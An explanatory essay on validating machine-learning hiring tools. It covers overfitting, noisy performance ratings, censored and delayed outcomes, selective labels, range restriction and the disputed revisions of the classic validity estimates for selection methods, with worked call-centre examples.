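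If a developer extracts 300 features from the résumés of 100 employees, and none of the features is related to performance, about 15 will still correlate with the ratings strongly enough to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.3, as high as that of a useful selection test. Ordinary regression, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of the features, can normally reproduce all 100 ratings exactly using any 99 of these features, but it will be useless for predicting the performance of new applicants. This is called overfitting, and Epistola (2022) warns in *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* that machine-learning methods are prone to it with fewer than about 1,000 cases.

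The standard precaution is to test the model on employees whose data were not used to fit it. A coincidence among the 70 people used for fitting is unlikely to recur among the other 30, so a model that has learned only coincidences will usually do badly in the test. But a test on 30 people is very imprecise. A correlation of 0.29 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.59. If the developer tries 20 models and reports the best test result, that result will be partly due to luck.

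Held-out testing also misses errors that appear in both groups. Suppose one manager at the call centre rates generously, and most of her team live in the same suburb. A random split puts some of her team in each group, so a model that gives people from that suburb higher scores will predict the held-out ratings too, even though living there is a sign of having a generous manager rather than of performing better.

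A developer can guard against this by holding out whole teams. Foster and colleagues suggest estimating each manager's leniency from all the ratings he has given and adjusting the ratings for it. That helps if the teams are about equally good, but it penalises a manager's staff if his team is better. Cucina and Hayes see another drawback, which is that on some forms each number stands for a described behaviour, and an adjusted number may no longer match the description.

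### Noise in training and noise in testing

Random errors in the training ratings do limited damage if there are enough ratings. Suppose people with call centre experience perform slightly better. Some will be rated too high and others too low, but over thousands of employees the errors nearly cancel out, and the average difference between experienced and inexperienced staff becomes clear. At a reliability of 0.52, a developer needs ratings for roughly twice as many employees as with perfect ratings. Given enough data, a model can predict performance more accurately than the reliability of its training ratings would suggest.

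Errors in the test ratings don't go away like this. With a million test employees, the call centre could measure its tool's correlation with a single supervisor's ratings very precisely, but the correlation would still be 0.29. Even a perfect model would reach only 0.72. To raise that limit, the employer needs better ratings of the people in the test, for example from a second supervisor. Comparing the two supervisors' ratings also shows the employer how reliable its own ratings are, so it doesn't need to borrow a figure from other companies.

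The limit is the same for every model tested on the same ratings, so an employer can still find out which of two models is better, but the difference is harder to see. True validities of 0.40 and 0.35 will show up as 0.29 and 0.25, a gap far too small to detect with 200 employees.

### Machine learning against ordinary regression

Allen and colleagues made such a comparison at an American telecommunications company. For 202 employees, they had scores on 20 scales of a behavioural questionnaire, and supervisors' ratings that the company promised to keep confidential. They fitted each method on 70% of the employees, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

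| Method | Average correlation with held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.173 |
| Score from the six most predictive scales | 0.159 |
| Ridge regression, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting | 0.116 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 0.055 |

The more elaborate methods did worse, but each method's correlation typically varied by about 0.11 from one split to another, as much as the gap between the best and worst methods. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of these differences, because they assume the 100 splits are independent when all of them reuse the same 202 people.

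The order changed with another performance measure. The company had scores for the quality of 169 employees' messages to customers. On this measure, ridge regression came first, at 0.233, ahead of the six scales at 0.208. The quality scores had a reliability of 0.83, far above the usual figure for supervisors' ratings. One study cannot prove that more reliable scores explain the change, but we would expect such a change if the elaborate methods had been fitting noise.

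Allen and colleagues also tested a smaller-scale approach that some vendors use, building a profile from ten top performers and ten poor ones. Its average correlations with held-out ratings ranged from −0.077 to 0.088, so it had almost no predictive value. pymetrics used a similar approach with at least 50 employees in each role, so its models may have done better. Allen and Affourtit worked for SHL, which sells traditional assessments and stands to benefit from these results. Even so, their explanation is plausible. They argue that 20 employees are too few and that sorting them into "top" and "bottom" throws away information about everyone in between.

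Epistola objects that 202 employees are too few to show the strengths of machine learning, and that Allen and colleagues tried only two machine-learning algorithms. But when Epistola predicted misconduct among military cadets and midshipmen in two studies, machine learning was no more valid than regression.

Campion takes a more favourable view of small samples. He cites a 2023 study by Landers and colleagues to suggest that machine learning may have an advantage when there are many variables and few people. This need not contradict Allen's results. Ordinary regression breaks down completely with 300 features and 100 employees, so a method that shrinks or discards most of the weights can easily do better. There is less to gain with 20 well-chosen scales and 200 employees, because regression already works tolerably. Extra features also help only if they carry information about performance.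 Campion, who is generally enthusiastic about these tools, reports that facial features and tone of voice have added little to prediction.

Machine learning has done best at scoring what applicants write and say. Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, report six studies from working selection systems. Some of the researchers work for Amazon or for Modern Hire and DDI, which sell assessments. One study used 7,017 answers from more than 6,000 applicants to over 50 organisations. Two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 for customer service and discussed any ratings more than a point apart. The model learned to predict their combined score. In other studies in the paper, models scored written and spoken answers at least as reliably as people did. Adding a model's scores for open-ended answers to an existing set of tests slightly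 improved the prediction of job performance.

The labels help to explain this success. Experts can score thousands of answers without waiting for anyone to be hired, and discussing their disagreements removes some of the noise. The model can therefore learn from plentiful data how to reduce each answer to a score or two. An employer with only 200 performance ratings then has to check just a few scores against them, instead of fitting hundreds of word counts. So far, most of the proven gain has been saved labour. A 2016 study that Campion cites estimated that computer scoring saved one organisation about $200,000 a year in assessors' time. He calls the prospect of better predictions from new kinds of data "a provocative opportunity rather than a confirmed finding".

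## The wait for outcomes, and the early signs used instead

Even 200 performance ratings take a long time to collect. Suppose the call centre hires 200 people during 2025 and rates each one after twelve months. The first ratings arrive in January 2026 and the last in December 2026. If a quarter of the recruits leave before their rating is due, the call centre will have 150 ratings.

A model launched in January 2027 was therefore trained on data about people who joined one to two years earlier. To evaluate the model's selections, the company then has to wait until the end of 2028 for ratings of everyone it hires in 2027. By then, nearly four years will have passed since the first people in the training data joined.

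### Recruits without a rating

The company could build its model sooner, in July 2026, but only people who joined in the first half of 2025 could have a rating by then. Everyone else's outcome would be censored, meaning it is still unknown because too little time has passed or the person has left.

Recent recruits are the easier problem. Leaving out everyone who joined after June halves the company's data, but it does little other harm if later recruits resemble earlier ones. Leavers cause more trouble because they often differ from the people who stay.

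Half of the 200 recruits, for example, might have worked in a call centre before. If everyone stayed for a year, 60 of the 100 experienced recruits would earn a good rating, compared with 50 of the 100 beginners. But 30 of the good experienced recruits leave for better jobs, and the company dismisses 20 of the weak beginners.

| Share with a good rating | Experienced | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone had stayed | 60% | 50% |
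| Dropping the leavers | 43% (30 of 70) | 63% (50 of 80) |
| Counting the leavers as failures | 30% (30 of 100) | 50% (50 of 100) |

Counting leavers as failures or dropping them from the data would train a model to score beginners above experienced recruits, who do the job better. Counting them as failures would be right if the company had dismissed them all for poor work, and dropping them would be harmless if they had left for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a partner's new job in another city. The company can avoid much of the damage by asking supervisors to rate people on the day they leave and record why they went.

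### Survival analysis

When the label is length of stay, survival analysis is a better method. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and it includes each person for as long as they can be observed.

Suppose the company hired 50 people at the start of each quarter of 2025. On 1 January 2026 it wants to know what share of recruits stay for a year, but only the January group has had time to do so. It divides the first year of employment into three-month periods. For each period, it calculates what share of the people it could observe from beginning to end stayed. Then it multiplies the four shares together.

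| Months in the job | People observed | Left | Stayed through the period | Stayed since joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 200 | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 4–6 | 135 | 9 | 93% | 84% |
| 7–9 | 84 | 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 10–12 | 40 | 2 | 95% | 76% |

After the first three months 180 people remain, but 45 of them joined in October and have no later record yet, so the second row starts with 135. The estimate is that 76% of recruits stay for a year. So far 35 people have left and 38 have completed a year, so using only people with a known outcome would give 52%, which is far too low. Assuming that everyone still employed will stay would give 83%, which is too high. The January group alone also happens to give 76%, but with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the estimate that uses all 200 people.

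To score applicants, a developer fits a model in which each feature raises or lowers the rate of leaving. A long commute, for example, might raise the monthly rate by 50%.

The method assumes that people who drop out of view would have left at the same rate as similar people who are still in view. That is reasonable for the October recruits, unless the company was hiring temporary staff for Christmas. The assumption is much less safe if the company uses the method to predict how soon recruits will reach a sales target. Anyone who quits before reaching it drops out of view and is treated as having had the same prospects as those who stayed. If struggling sellers are the most likely to quit, the forecast will be too optimistic. Sales records alone cannot show whether this is so, because nobody sees what the leavers would have sold.

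A fixed cut-off is simpler. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, used one to leave out insurance agents who had been in the job for less than 122 days and had not reached a sales target.

### Do the same people stay on top?

A rating at twelve months is itself an early sign if the company cares about performance over the next five years. Pooled studies suggest that the correlation between one year's performance and the next is between 0.67 and 0.85, after correcting for measurement error. Dunlap's formula converts this to a 73% to 82% chance that the better of two employees this year would still be better next year. The correlation falls as the time between measurements grows, but it seems to level off above zero.

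When people's performance rankings change over time in this way, psychologists call performance a dynamic criterion, and they have argued about how much this matters for selection. If the rankings change, a test that predicts first-year performance well may predict fifth-year performance badly. In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander argued that apparent declines in predictive accuracy came from flaws in the data, such as later performance measures that were less reliable or had a narrower spread.

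Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, tested this explanation. They gathered 54 sequences of results in which researchers had compared one test with performance on at least three occasions. The studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years and covered activities from laboratory exercises to flying and professional baseball. Validity fell over time in 44 of the sequences, and the average change across all 54 was a drop of 0.15. A test whose validity fell from 0.30 to 0.15 would rank 55% of pairs correctly instead of 60%.

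Correcting for the flaws usually made the decline steeper, the opposite of what Barrett and his co-authors had predicted. But the size of the corrected decline is uncertain. Hulin and colleagues could make both corrections for only 14 sequences, where the median decline was 0.29 but the mean was 0.60. Nine in ten studies did not report how reliable their measures were, so the researchers usually had to estimate reliability from the correlation between one trial and the next. If people's true ranking changes between trials, this method counts the change as measurement error.

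Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, replied that few of the studies had compared selection tests with performance in real jobs. This objection is serious because people who practise following a moving target for an hour learn very fast, and the best performers in the first ten minutes may well not be the best at the end. A call centre worker's performance probably changes much less between her first and second years.

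Even in one setting, some predictors can weaken over time while others do not. Studies of more than 20 law schools found that the admission test predicted grades less well with each year of study, while undergraduate grades predicted them about as well in the third year as in the first. In the US military's hands-on tests, the least able recruits were still behind after three years. Some decline is likely in many jobs, but 0.15 is a poor guide to its size in any particular job.

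How much a decline matters also depends on its cause. Hulin and colleagues considered whether experienced workers need different abilities from beginners, and whether people's own abilities change as they practise. In either case, a selection test becomes less useful with time. They also discussed a social explanation, in which weak performers work harder to catch up with their colleagues and strong ones ease off. The test would then stop predicting who is best within the team, but the company would still benefit from having hired a better team.

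### Signs that arrive sooner

Few employers want to wait five years, or even one, so they look for something they can measure earlier.

**Training grades** arrive within weeks. The US military long used them to check its entrance test because they were available, credible and reasonably reliable, and because training failures were expensive. But grades come mainly from written exams, which can be a weak guide to hands-on performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) compared soldiers' scores on tests of classroom learning with their hands-on performance in nine Army jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for administrative specialists, 0.23 for tank crews and 0.14 for military police. In an extreme case, the wartime pilot tests predicted success in training but not in combat. Grades from ordinary records have further problems because some people retake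 exams and some courses grade whole groups together.

**Thirty-day retention** is quicker still, and researchers have used it to judge an experiment with AI interviewers. With this label, the call centre could launch its model in February 2026 instead of January 2027. But if only ten of its 200 recruits leave in the first month, the model will have few examples of leavers to learn from. Like any record of length of stay, this label also doesn't measure how well people do the job.

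**Ramp-up speed**, the time a recruit takes to reach a set standard, is closer to performance. It suits sales jobs, where an employer can record when someone reaches a target. But it favors people who already know the product or the software, and they may not stay ahead once everyone else has learned it.

### When an early sign can stand in for a later one

Economists have worked out when early signs can replace a late outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several early signs, called surrogates, into one forecast of that outcome. Suppose the call centre wants to know after three months whether a new hiring tool will raise ratings at twelve months.

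It starts with past recruits, whose early signs and twelve-month ratings it already has. From their records it fits a formula, h(S), that predicts the later rating from early signs S such as training grades and sales in the first three months. Next, it fills some vacancies with the new tool and others with the old process, choosing at random which to use for each vacancy. After three months it applies the formula to both groups of recruits and compares the averages:

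estimated effect on later ratings = average h(S) with the new tool − average h(S) with the old process

Early signs can replace twelve-month ratings in evaluating a hiring tool only if they capture the tool's whole effect on later performance. Two recruits with the same early record must have the same expected rating at twelve months, whichever process selected them. The link between early signs and later ratings must also be the same now as it was for past recruits.

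Athey and her co-authors tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using employment data from only the first year and a half. This doesn't show that the method will work for hiring.

The condition would fail in the following case. Suppose the call centre's past recruits were mostly beginners, and the quick starters among them tended to be the good sellers. Each extra policy sold in the first month was associated with an extra half a policy per month a year later. The new tool favours people who have sold insurance before. They sell eight more policies than other recruits in the first month, so the formula forecasts a lasting gain of four a month. But they are ahead only because they already know the products. Beginners learn them within six months, and the gain disappears. A beginner with the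 same early sales would have been a better hire, which the condition rules out.

More early signs can help. If the formula included previous experience and how fast each recruit was improving, it might separate talent from a head start. The company should also compare the forecast with the actual ratings when they arrive. One successful forecast would not prove that the method will work for the next tool, which may favour different people.

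The surrogate index also has a narrower purpose than a hiring model, because it estimates only how much a change in process raises average performance. An early sign could be good enough for that but too crude a label for ranking individual applicants.

### When the job changes

A model can also go out of date because the world changes after its training data end, which developers call drift. Suppose the call centre gives its staff an AI assistant in 2027 that suggests answers during calls. Staff would then have less need to know the products by heart and more need to spot wrong suggestions. A model trained on 2025 recruits would still favour people who memorise well.

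AI may also change how much selection matters. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) cites some studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, including one of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, and others in which stronger workers gained more. If the assistant helps the call centre's weakest staff most, the differences between employees will shrink. If the variance of true performance halved while the noise in supervisors' ratings stayed the same, a reliability of 0.52 would fall to 0.35, and a tool with a true validity of 0.40 would appear to have a validity of 0.24 instead of 0.29. The tool would also be worth less to the company, since a good recruit would outperform a poor one by less. If stronger staff gain more, the tool's apparent validity and its value to the company would both rise.

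### When applications change

The evidence that applications have changed is better, and much of it comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Before language models were common, a proposal tailored to the job description was a sign that the applicant had made some effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score proposals for coding jobs out of 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job.

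In the earlier period, employers valued tailoring enough that a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Among 8,185 people who got the job, each extra point for tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star review. Among 1,659 people hired for jobs posted after March 2024, the association was almost exactly zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything close to the old figure.

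Proposals had lost this value because they no longer showed how much trouble the applicant had taken. Before language models, most proposals took less than two minutes, an effort that an AI tool could easily replace. The average score was 5.2 in that period and 11.9 for proposals written with the website's own AI tool. People who spent longer applying were still more likely to earn five stars, but employers could not see how long anyone had spent.

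These results cover only people who were hired, and employers may have chosen them differently in the two periods. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because these figures come from a model, they are a rough guide to what could happen.

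Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded when Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool in April 2023. Across more than five million applications, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and hearing back grew 22% stronger. The first change showed up within a month. They found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed, but their data end in September 2023, and those totals could stay the same even if weaker workers were getting more of the jobs.

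A model trained on twelve-month ratings could not adjust within a month to a change in applications. If tailored letters predicted good ratings among the call centre's 2025 recruits, the model launched in 2027 would keep rewarding such letters after AI had made them easy to produce. Testing it on a random sample of 2025 recruits held back from training would not reveal the problem, because they wrote their letters under the same conditions as the rest. Testing it on the most recent recruits with ratings would be better, though even they joined at least a year earlier.

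AI can make some applications less informative and others more so. Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,100 participants, who wrote pitches for jobs or start-up funding. According to Columbia Business School, each person wrote two pitches in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then judged the writers' expertise. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. But it made their judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, because it helped experts more than non-experts. Poor English may have been hiding what the experts knew. The experiments measured expertise, not later job performance, so they show only that AI can change what employers learn from an application.

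One response is to rely more on qualifications and work history. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, support this with a mathematical model in which applicants differ in how well they can polish their application materials. As those differences grow, the best hiring rule comes to depend on qualifications and history alone, if the effort applicants spend on polishing counts against a rule. But newcomers have little history to show. Reputation and other visible characteristics may also be poor substitutes for application materials. Galdin and Silbert estimate that these characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability among coders. Qian and Yu suggest hiring people with strong records directly while letting some others compete on their application materials.

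Another response is to test applicants without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests this may restore a test's value as a signal. Banning AI may also put people off. When the programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, the remaining answers were longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part. If call centre staff now work with an AI assistant all day, a test that forbids one also leaves out part of the job.

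## Outcomes are missing for everyone who was rejected

The call centre will eventually have a rating or a leaving date for everyone it hired, but never for the people it turned down.

Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes we see. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, credit the idea to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and study it in medicine. A hospital may learn whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test, and researchers often record untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often than men.

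An employer would make the same mistake if it recorded rejected applicants as poor employees. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two towns, and half of each group would do the job well. Recruiters hire 60 people from the first town and 20 from the second, choosing no better than chance within each. The records will then show 30 good employees from the first town and 10 from the second, although the groups are equally able.

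Developers can avoid this by training only on the people the employer hired. But a correlation among those people can be much weaker than among all applicants, or even have the opposite sign.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

If the call centre hires the 20% of applicants who score highest on some tool, its hires' scores will vary little, so they will explain little of the variation in performance. Psychologists call this narrowing of scores "range restriction" and measure it by u, the standard deviation of scores among hires divided by the standard deviation among applicants.

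The effect on a validity coefficient follows in a few steps. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants, and scale both to unit variance. Performance then equals ρ times the score, plus an independent term with variance 1 − ρ². Hiring on the score alone leaves ρ and the independent term as they were, but it reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to u. Among hires, the part of performance that goes with the score has a standard deviation of ρu, and performance as a whole has a variance of ρ²u² + 1 − ρ². Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

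restricted r = ρu / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1))

If scores follow a normal distribution and the company hires the top 20%, u, the ratio of the standard deviation of scores among hires to that among all applicants, is about 0.47. Among those hires, a true correlation of 0.40 shrinks to 0.20, or to 0.14 if noisy ratings have already lowered it to 0.29. Even with 200 hires, the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 runs from 0.00 to 0.27, so the company could easily conclude that the tool is worthless.

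| Share of applicants hired on the score | u | A true 0.40 appears as | With noisy ratings as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2% (10 of 500) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The tool ranks applicants equally well in every row. It just looks worse the more strictly the company uses it.

Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among applicants:

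ρ = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends correcting for unreliable ratings first, because researchers usually estimate reliability among people already hired. That correction raises the 0.14 to 0.20, and correcting for range restriction then raises it to 0.40.

The corrected coefficient is only as accurate as the figure for u. To calculate u, the company needs the scores of the applicants it rejected as well as those it hired. It can't work u out from the share of applicants it hires, because that assumes it hired on the score alone, and Sackett and colleagues say employers almost never do. If the call centre hires a fifth of its applicants, mainly on their interviews, using the u of 0.47 implied by that share would roughly double a coefficient that may have needed little correction.

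### When selection reverses a relation

Suppose 1,000 people apply for sales jobs. Half have sales experience and half have drive, and the two traits are unrelated. Someone with neither has a 20% chance of success. Drive raises the chance by 40 percentage points and experience by 10. The firm hires anyone with at least one of the two traits.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of success | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
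| Neither trait | 250 | 20% | No |
| Experience only | 250 | 30% | Yes |
| Drive only | 250 | 60% | Yes |
| Both traits | 250 | 70% | Yes |

Among all applicants, 50% of those with experience would succeed, compared with 40% of those without. Among the 750 people the firm hires, those with experience still succeed 50% of the time, but those without succeed 60% of the time because every one of them has drive. So although experience improves an applicant's chance of success, the firm's records link it with a lower success rate.

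A model trained on those records would give inexperienced applicants higher scores. If the firm used it to fill 500 jobs from another 1,000 applicants like these, it would pick the 500 without experience, and 40% would succeed. If the firm chose at random, about 45% would succeed.

This problem arises because the firm selected on something it did not record. If it had recorded who had drive, a model could compare people among the driven hires and find that experience adds ten points. But recruiters often form an impression in an interview and record only the decision. Training on hires alone works if the model has all the information that both influenced the recruiters and is related to performance. Even then, the firm would have no performance data on people with neither drive nor experience, because it never hires them. Chang and Wiens make the same point about patients who are very different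 from anyone doctors test.

### Ten thousand insurance agents

This problem affects one of the largest recent studies linking job applications to later performance, Shafiq's analysis of 10,765 agents whom a large American insurer hired between 2022 and 2025. Shafiq is the founder and chief executive of AI Synapse, which supplied the insurer's scoring system, so he has a financial interest in the results.

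Shafiq labelled agents by whether they reached a sales target set by the insurer. His 122-day cut-off excluded 403 agents who had not yet had enough time to reach the target. Of the remaining 10,362, about a third had succeeded. A few of the agents he counted as failures probably needed more time, since one in ten successful agents took more than 122 days.

Software had extracted 8,181 different skill keywords from the agents' application profiles. Shafiq tested whether each of the 3,597 keywords listed by at least five agents predicted reaching the sales target. Because thousands of tests produce many false alarms, he used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. No keyword predicted success, and 30 predicted failure. The typical keyword was associated with 25% lower odds of reaching the target.

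He also grouped keywords into the categories that insurers traditionally look for. Of agents with insurance experience on their profiles, 28.0% reached the target, compared with 33.7% of the others. The figures were 24.9% for agents who listed a licence and 33.1% for those who did not. Shafiq concludes that screening by keyword fails. He calculates that requiring insurance experience would have excluded 2,863 successful agents, who brought in $17.7 million in annual premiums.

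The test for individual keywords was so strict that most had little chance of passing. Five agents who shared a keyword would all succeed by luck about four times in 1,000, but to pass, a result had to be so unlikely that luck would produce it only about 14 times in a million. "Weddings" was the most promising keyword with a reasonable number of agents. Of the 74 agents who listed it, 47% reached the target, but it needed roughly 56% to pass. Shafiq acknowledges that a less strict test might have found a few useful keywords.

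The 3,597 results also aren't independent of one another. Agents who listed more than 50 skills succeeded less often than those who listed ten or fewer (23% against 36%), and each long list lowers the figures for dozens of keywords at once. List length may depend on when an agent was hired. The success rate fell from 41.5% for people hired in 2022 to 21.1% for those hired in 2025, and Shafiq notes that the software may have extracted more skills from recent applications. Hiring date can't fully explain the result for insurance experience, though, because it also appeared among 2023 hires alone and among 2025 hires alone.

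A larger difficulty is that everyone in the data got the job. The insurer's recruiters had required insurance experience for years, according to Shafiq, yet only 21% of the people hired had it on their profiles. The software may have missed it in some cases. Otherwise, recruiters must have made exceptions, presumably for people who had something else to offer, such as a strong recommendation or an impressive interview. Those hires would be like the driven beginners in the sales example. In that example, a ten-point advantage among applicants became a ten-point disadvantage among hires, and the gap at the insurer was less than six points.

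So insurance experience may well help among applicants. It may also hurt, as Shafiq suspects, because experienced agents bring habits that don't suit their new employer. Data on hires alone fit both explanations, so they cannot show that a keyword is useless for screening applicants. They do suggest that the insurer has no reason to expect more from the experienced agents it already employs than from its other agents.

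Selection is unlikely to explain every negative keyword. "Professional Cleaning" was another of the 30, and insurers probably don't favour applicants who list it. Someone with a cleaning background would have had to impress the recruiters in another way, so such hires should look better than similar applicants. This keyword's link with failure may be real, or it may come from the timing problem.

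The figure of 2,863 lost agents is also a misleading measure of what the insurer would lose by using a filter. The same filter would have excluded roughly 5,400 agents who didn't reach the target. The insurer would also have filled at least some of the vacancies with experienced applicants it had turned away, and nobody knows how they would have performed.

Shafiq does allow for selection when he evaluates his own product. Among 714 agents hired in 2025 after managers had seen their scores, a random successful agent had a 57% chance of outscoring a random unsuccessful one, where 50% would be pure luck. He calls this a lower bound because managers had already used the scores to reject applicants. That is fair, but recruiters had also used keywords to reject applicants. Among agents hired before 2025, when the scores played no part in hiring, the figure was 52% for his score and 56% for keywords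 combined with where the application came from. A commercial personality test reached 65%, but on only 229 agents, in places where managers had chosen to use it.

The insurer could easily check whether selection is a likely explanation by comparing how often it hired applicants with and without insurance experience. If it hired experienced applicants at a much higher rate, the inexperienced ones it hired were probably exceptional. Finding out how rejected applicants would have performed takes statistical adjustment or deliberate experiments.

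### Why the standard estimates fell

Psychologists have corrected for range restriction for decades, but they now actively dispute how much to correct. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a table of how well different selection methods predict job performance, corrected for range restriction and unreliable ratings. It became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued that many of its figures were too high.

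Sackett and colleagues accepted the formulas. In their 2023 paper, they explain that the problem was which studies the corrections came from. Few validation studies report the spread of scores among applicants, so reviewers averaged u across the studies that did and applied the average to all the rest. Those studies had followed applicants through hiring, and selection can narrow scores a great deal when the employer uses the test to choose. But about 80% of the studies in these reviews were concurrent, meaning researchers tested people who already had the job. The employer had hired them by other means, so their scores on the new test probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have.

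According to Sackett and colleagues, indirect selection of this kind matters only when the new test correlates at about 0.70 or more with whatever the employer used to hire. Different kinds of selection method rarely correlate above 0.50. So when they had no sound estimate of how much narrower the spread of test scores was among hires than among applicants, they made no correction, preferring to underestimate validity rather than overstate it.

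| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questions, weighted by past data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
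| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, not the new approach to corrections. Structured interviews now rank first, while work sample tests ranked first in 1998. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers to a common standard. The estimate for unstructured interviews halved. By Dunlap's formula, an ability test would now rank 60% of random pairs of applicants correctly, down from 67%.

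The last column may matter more to an employer than the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies so much between settings that a cautious employer might prefer weighted biographical questions. This older method resembles a hiring algorithm because its designers keep the answers that predicted performance among past employees. Developing the questions also requires large samples.

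Estimates of the validity of ability tests have since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled studies from this century and put it at 0.22, which means the higher scorer is the better performer in 57% of pairs. Sackett and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of that work, mention as a possible reason that fewer of the jobs are now in manufacturing and teamwork counts for more in how employers judge performance.

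When employers combine several methods, the drop in validity is much smaller than the table suggests. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of five common methods. The average was 0.51 with the old estimates and 0.47 with the new.

### The objections

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to a general rule against correcting concurrent studies. They report that u, the ratio of the standard deviation of scores among employees to that among applicants, averages about 0.70 for ability tests and 0.90 for personality tests, so leaving out the correction understates the validity of ability tests more. They add that even a u of 0.90 can require a substantial correction.

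A good existing hiring process can hide much of a new tool's value even when u is close to 1. Suppose the call centre hired the top fifth of its applicants on interview ratings that correlate at 0.50 with a new tool's scores. The spread of those scores would be only 10% narrower among the hires than among all applicants, so u would be 0.90. Suppose also that the tool's true validity is 0.40. If the interview ratings predicted performance at 0.20, the tool's validity would appear to be 0.36 among the hires. If they predicted performance as well as the tool does, it would appear to be only 0.29.

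When applicants' scores are unavailable, Oh and colleagues would estimate the spread of scores from national test norms, then reduce it somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024) say in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools is a source of overcorrection for ability tests. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* is a reply by Sackett and his co-authors to an earlier critique by Oh and others, and in it they say they endorse corrections when researchers have the information to make them.

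The argument over ability tests depends largely on studies of one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery of the US Employment Service. Hunter had no applicant scores for it in 1983, so he pooled the scores of workers from many jobs and treated their spread as the spread among applicants. This gave a u of 0.67, a large restriction, and some critics want to keep that figure. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that a newer set of studies of the same test, with about 38,000 people, shows very little restriction. They also calculate a u of 0.86 from a 2019 reanalysis of the original reports.

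The choice between those two figures considerably affects the size of the correction. The revised estimate of 0.31 for ability tests includes no correction for range restriction. As a rough guide, the formula for direct selection would raise it to 0.44 if u were 0.67, but only to 0.35 if u were 0.86.

Both sides cite a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh and colleagues use it to argue that studies of applicants and of current employees give similar results, and so must have similar range restriction. But the review also gave separate results for applicant studies in which the employer had used the test to hire. The average observed validity of ability tests was 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for applicants when the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 for applicants when it did. Sackett and his co-authors would expect that order, though the differences are modest.

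A more recent study, *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025), also favours them. It compared existing customers at two financial institutions with applicants, whose scores had not been narrowed by selection. Validity did not differ significantly between the two groups, and correcting the existing customers' figures would probably have overestimated validity. But these were consumers, so the result is weak evidence about how employers' choices narrow scores.

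Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, criticize the use of supervisors' ratings as the performance measure in most of the evidence, because they think these ratings omit too much of the job. They point out that ability tests predict handgun marksmanship better than they predict ratings of overall performance. Sackett and his co-authors accept that ability may matter more for training and for technical parts of a job, and they limit their conclusions to supervisors' ratings.

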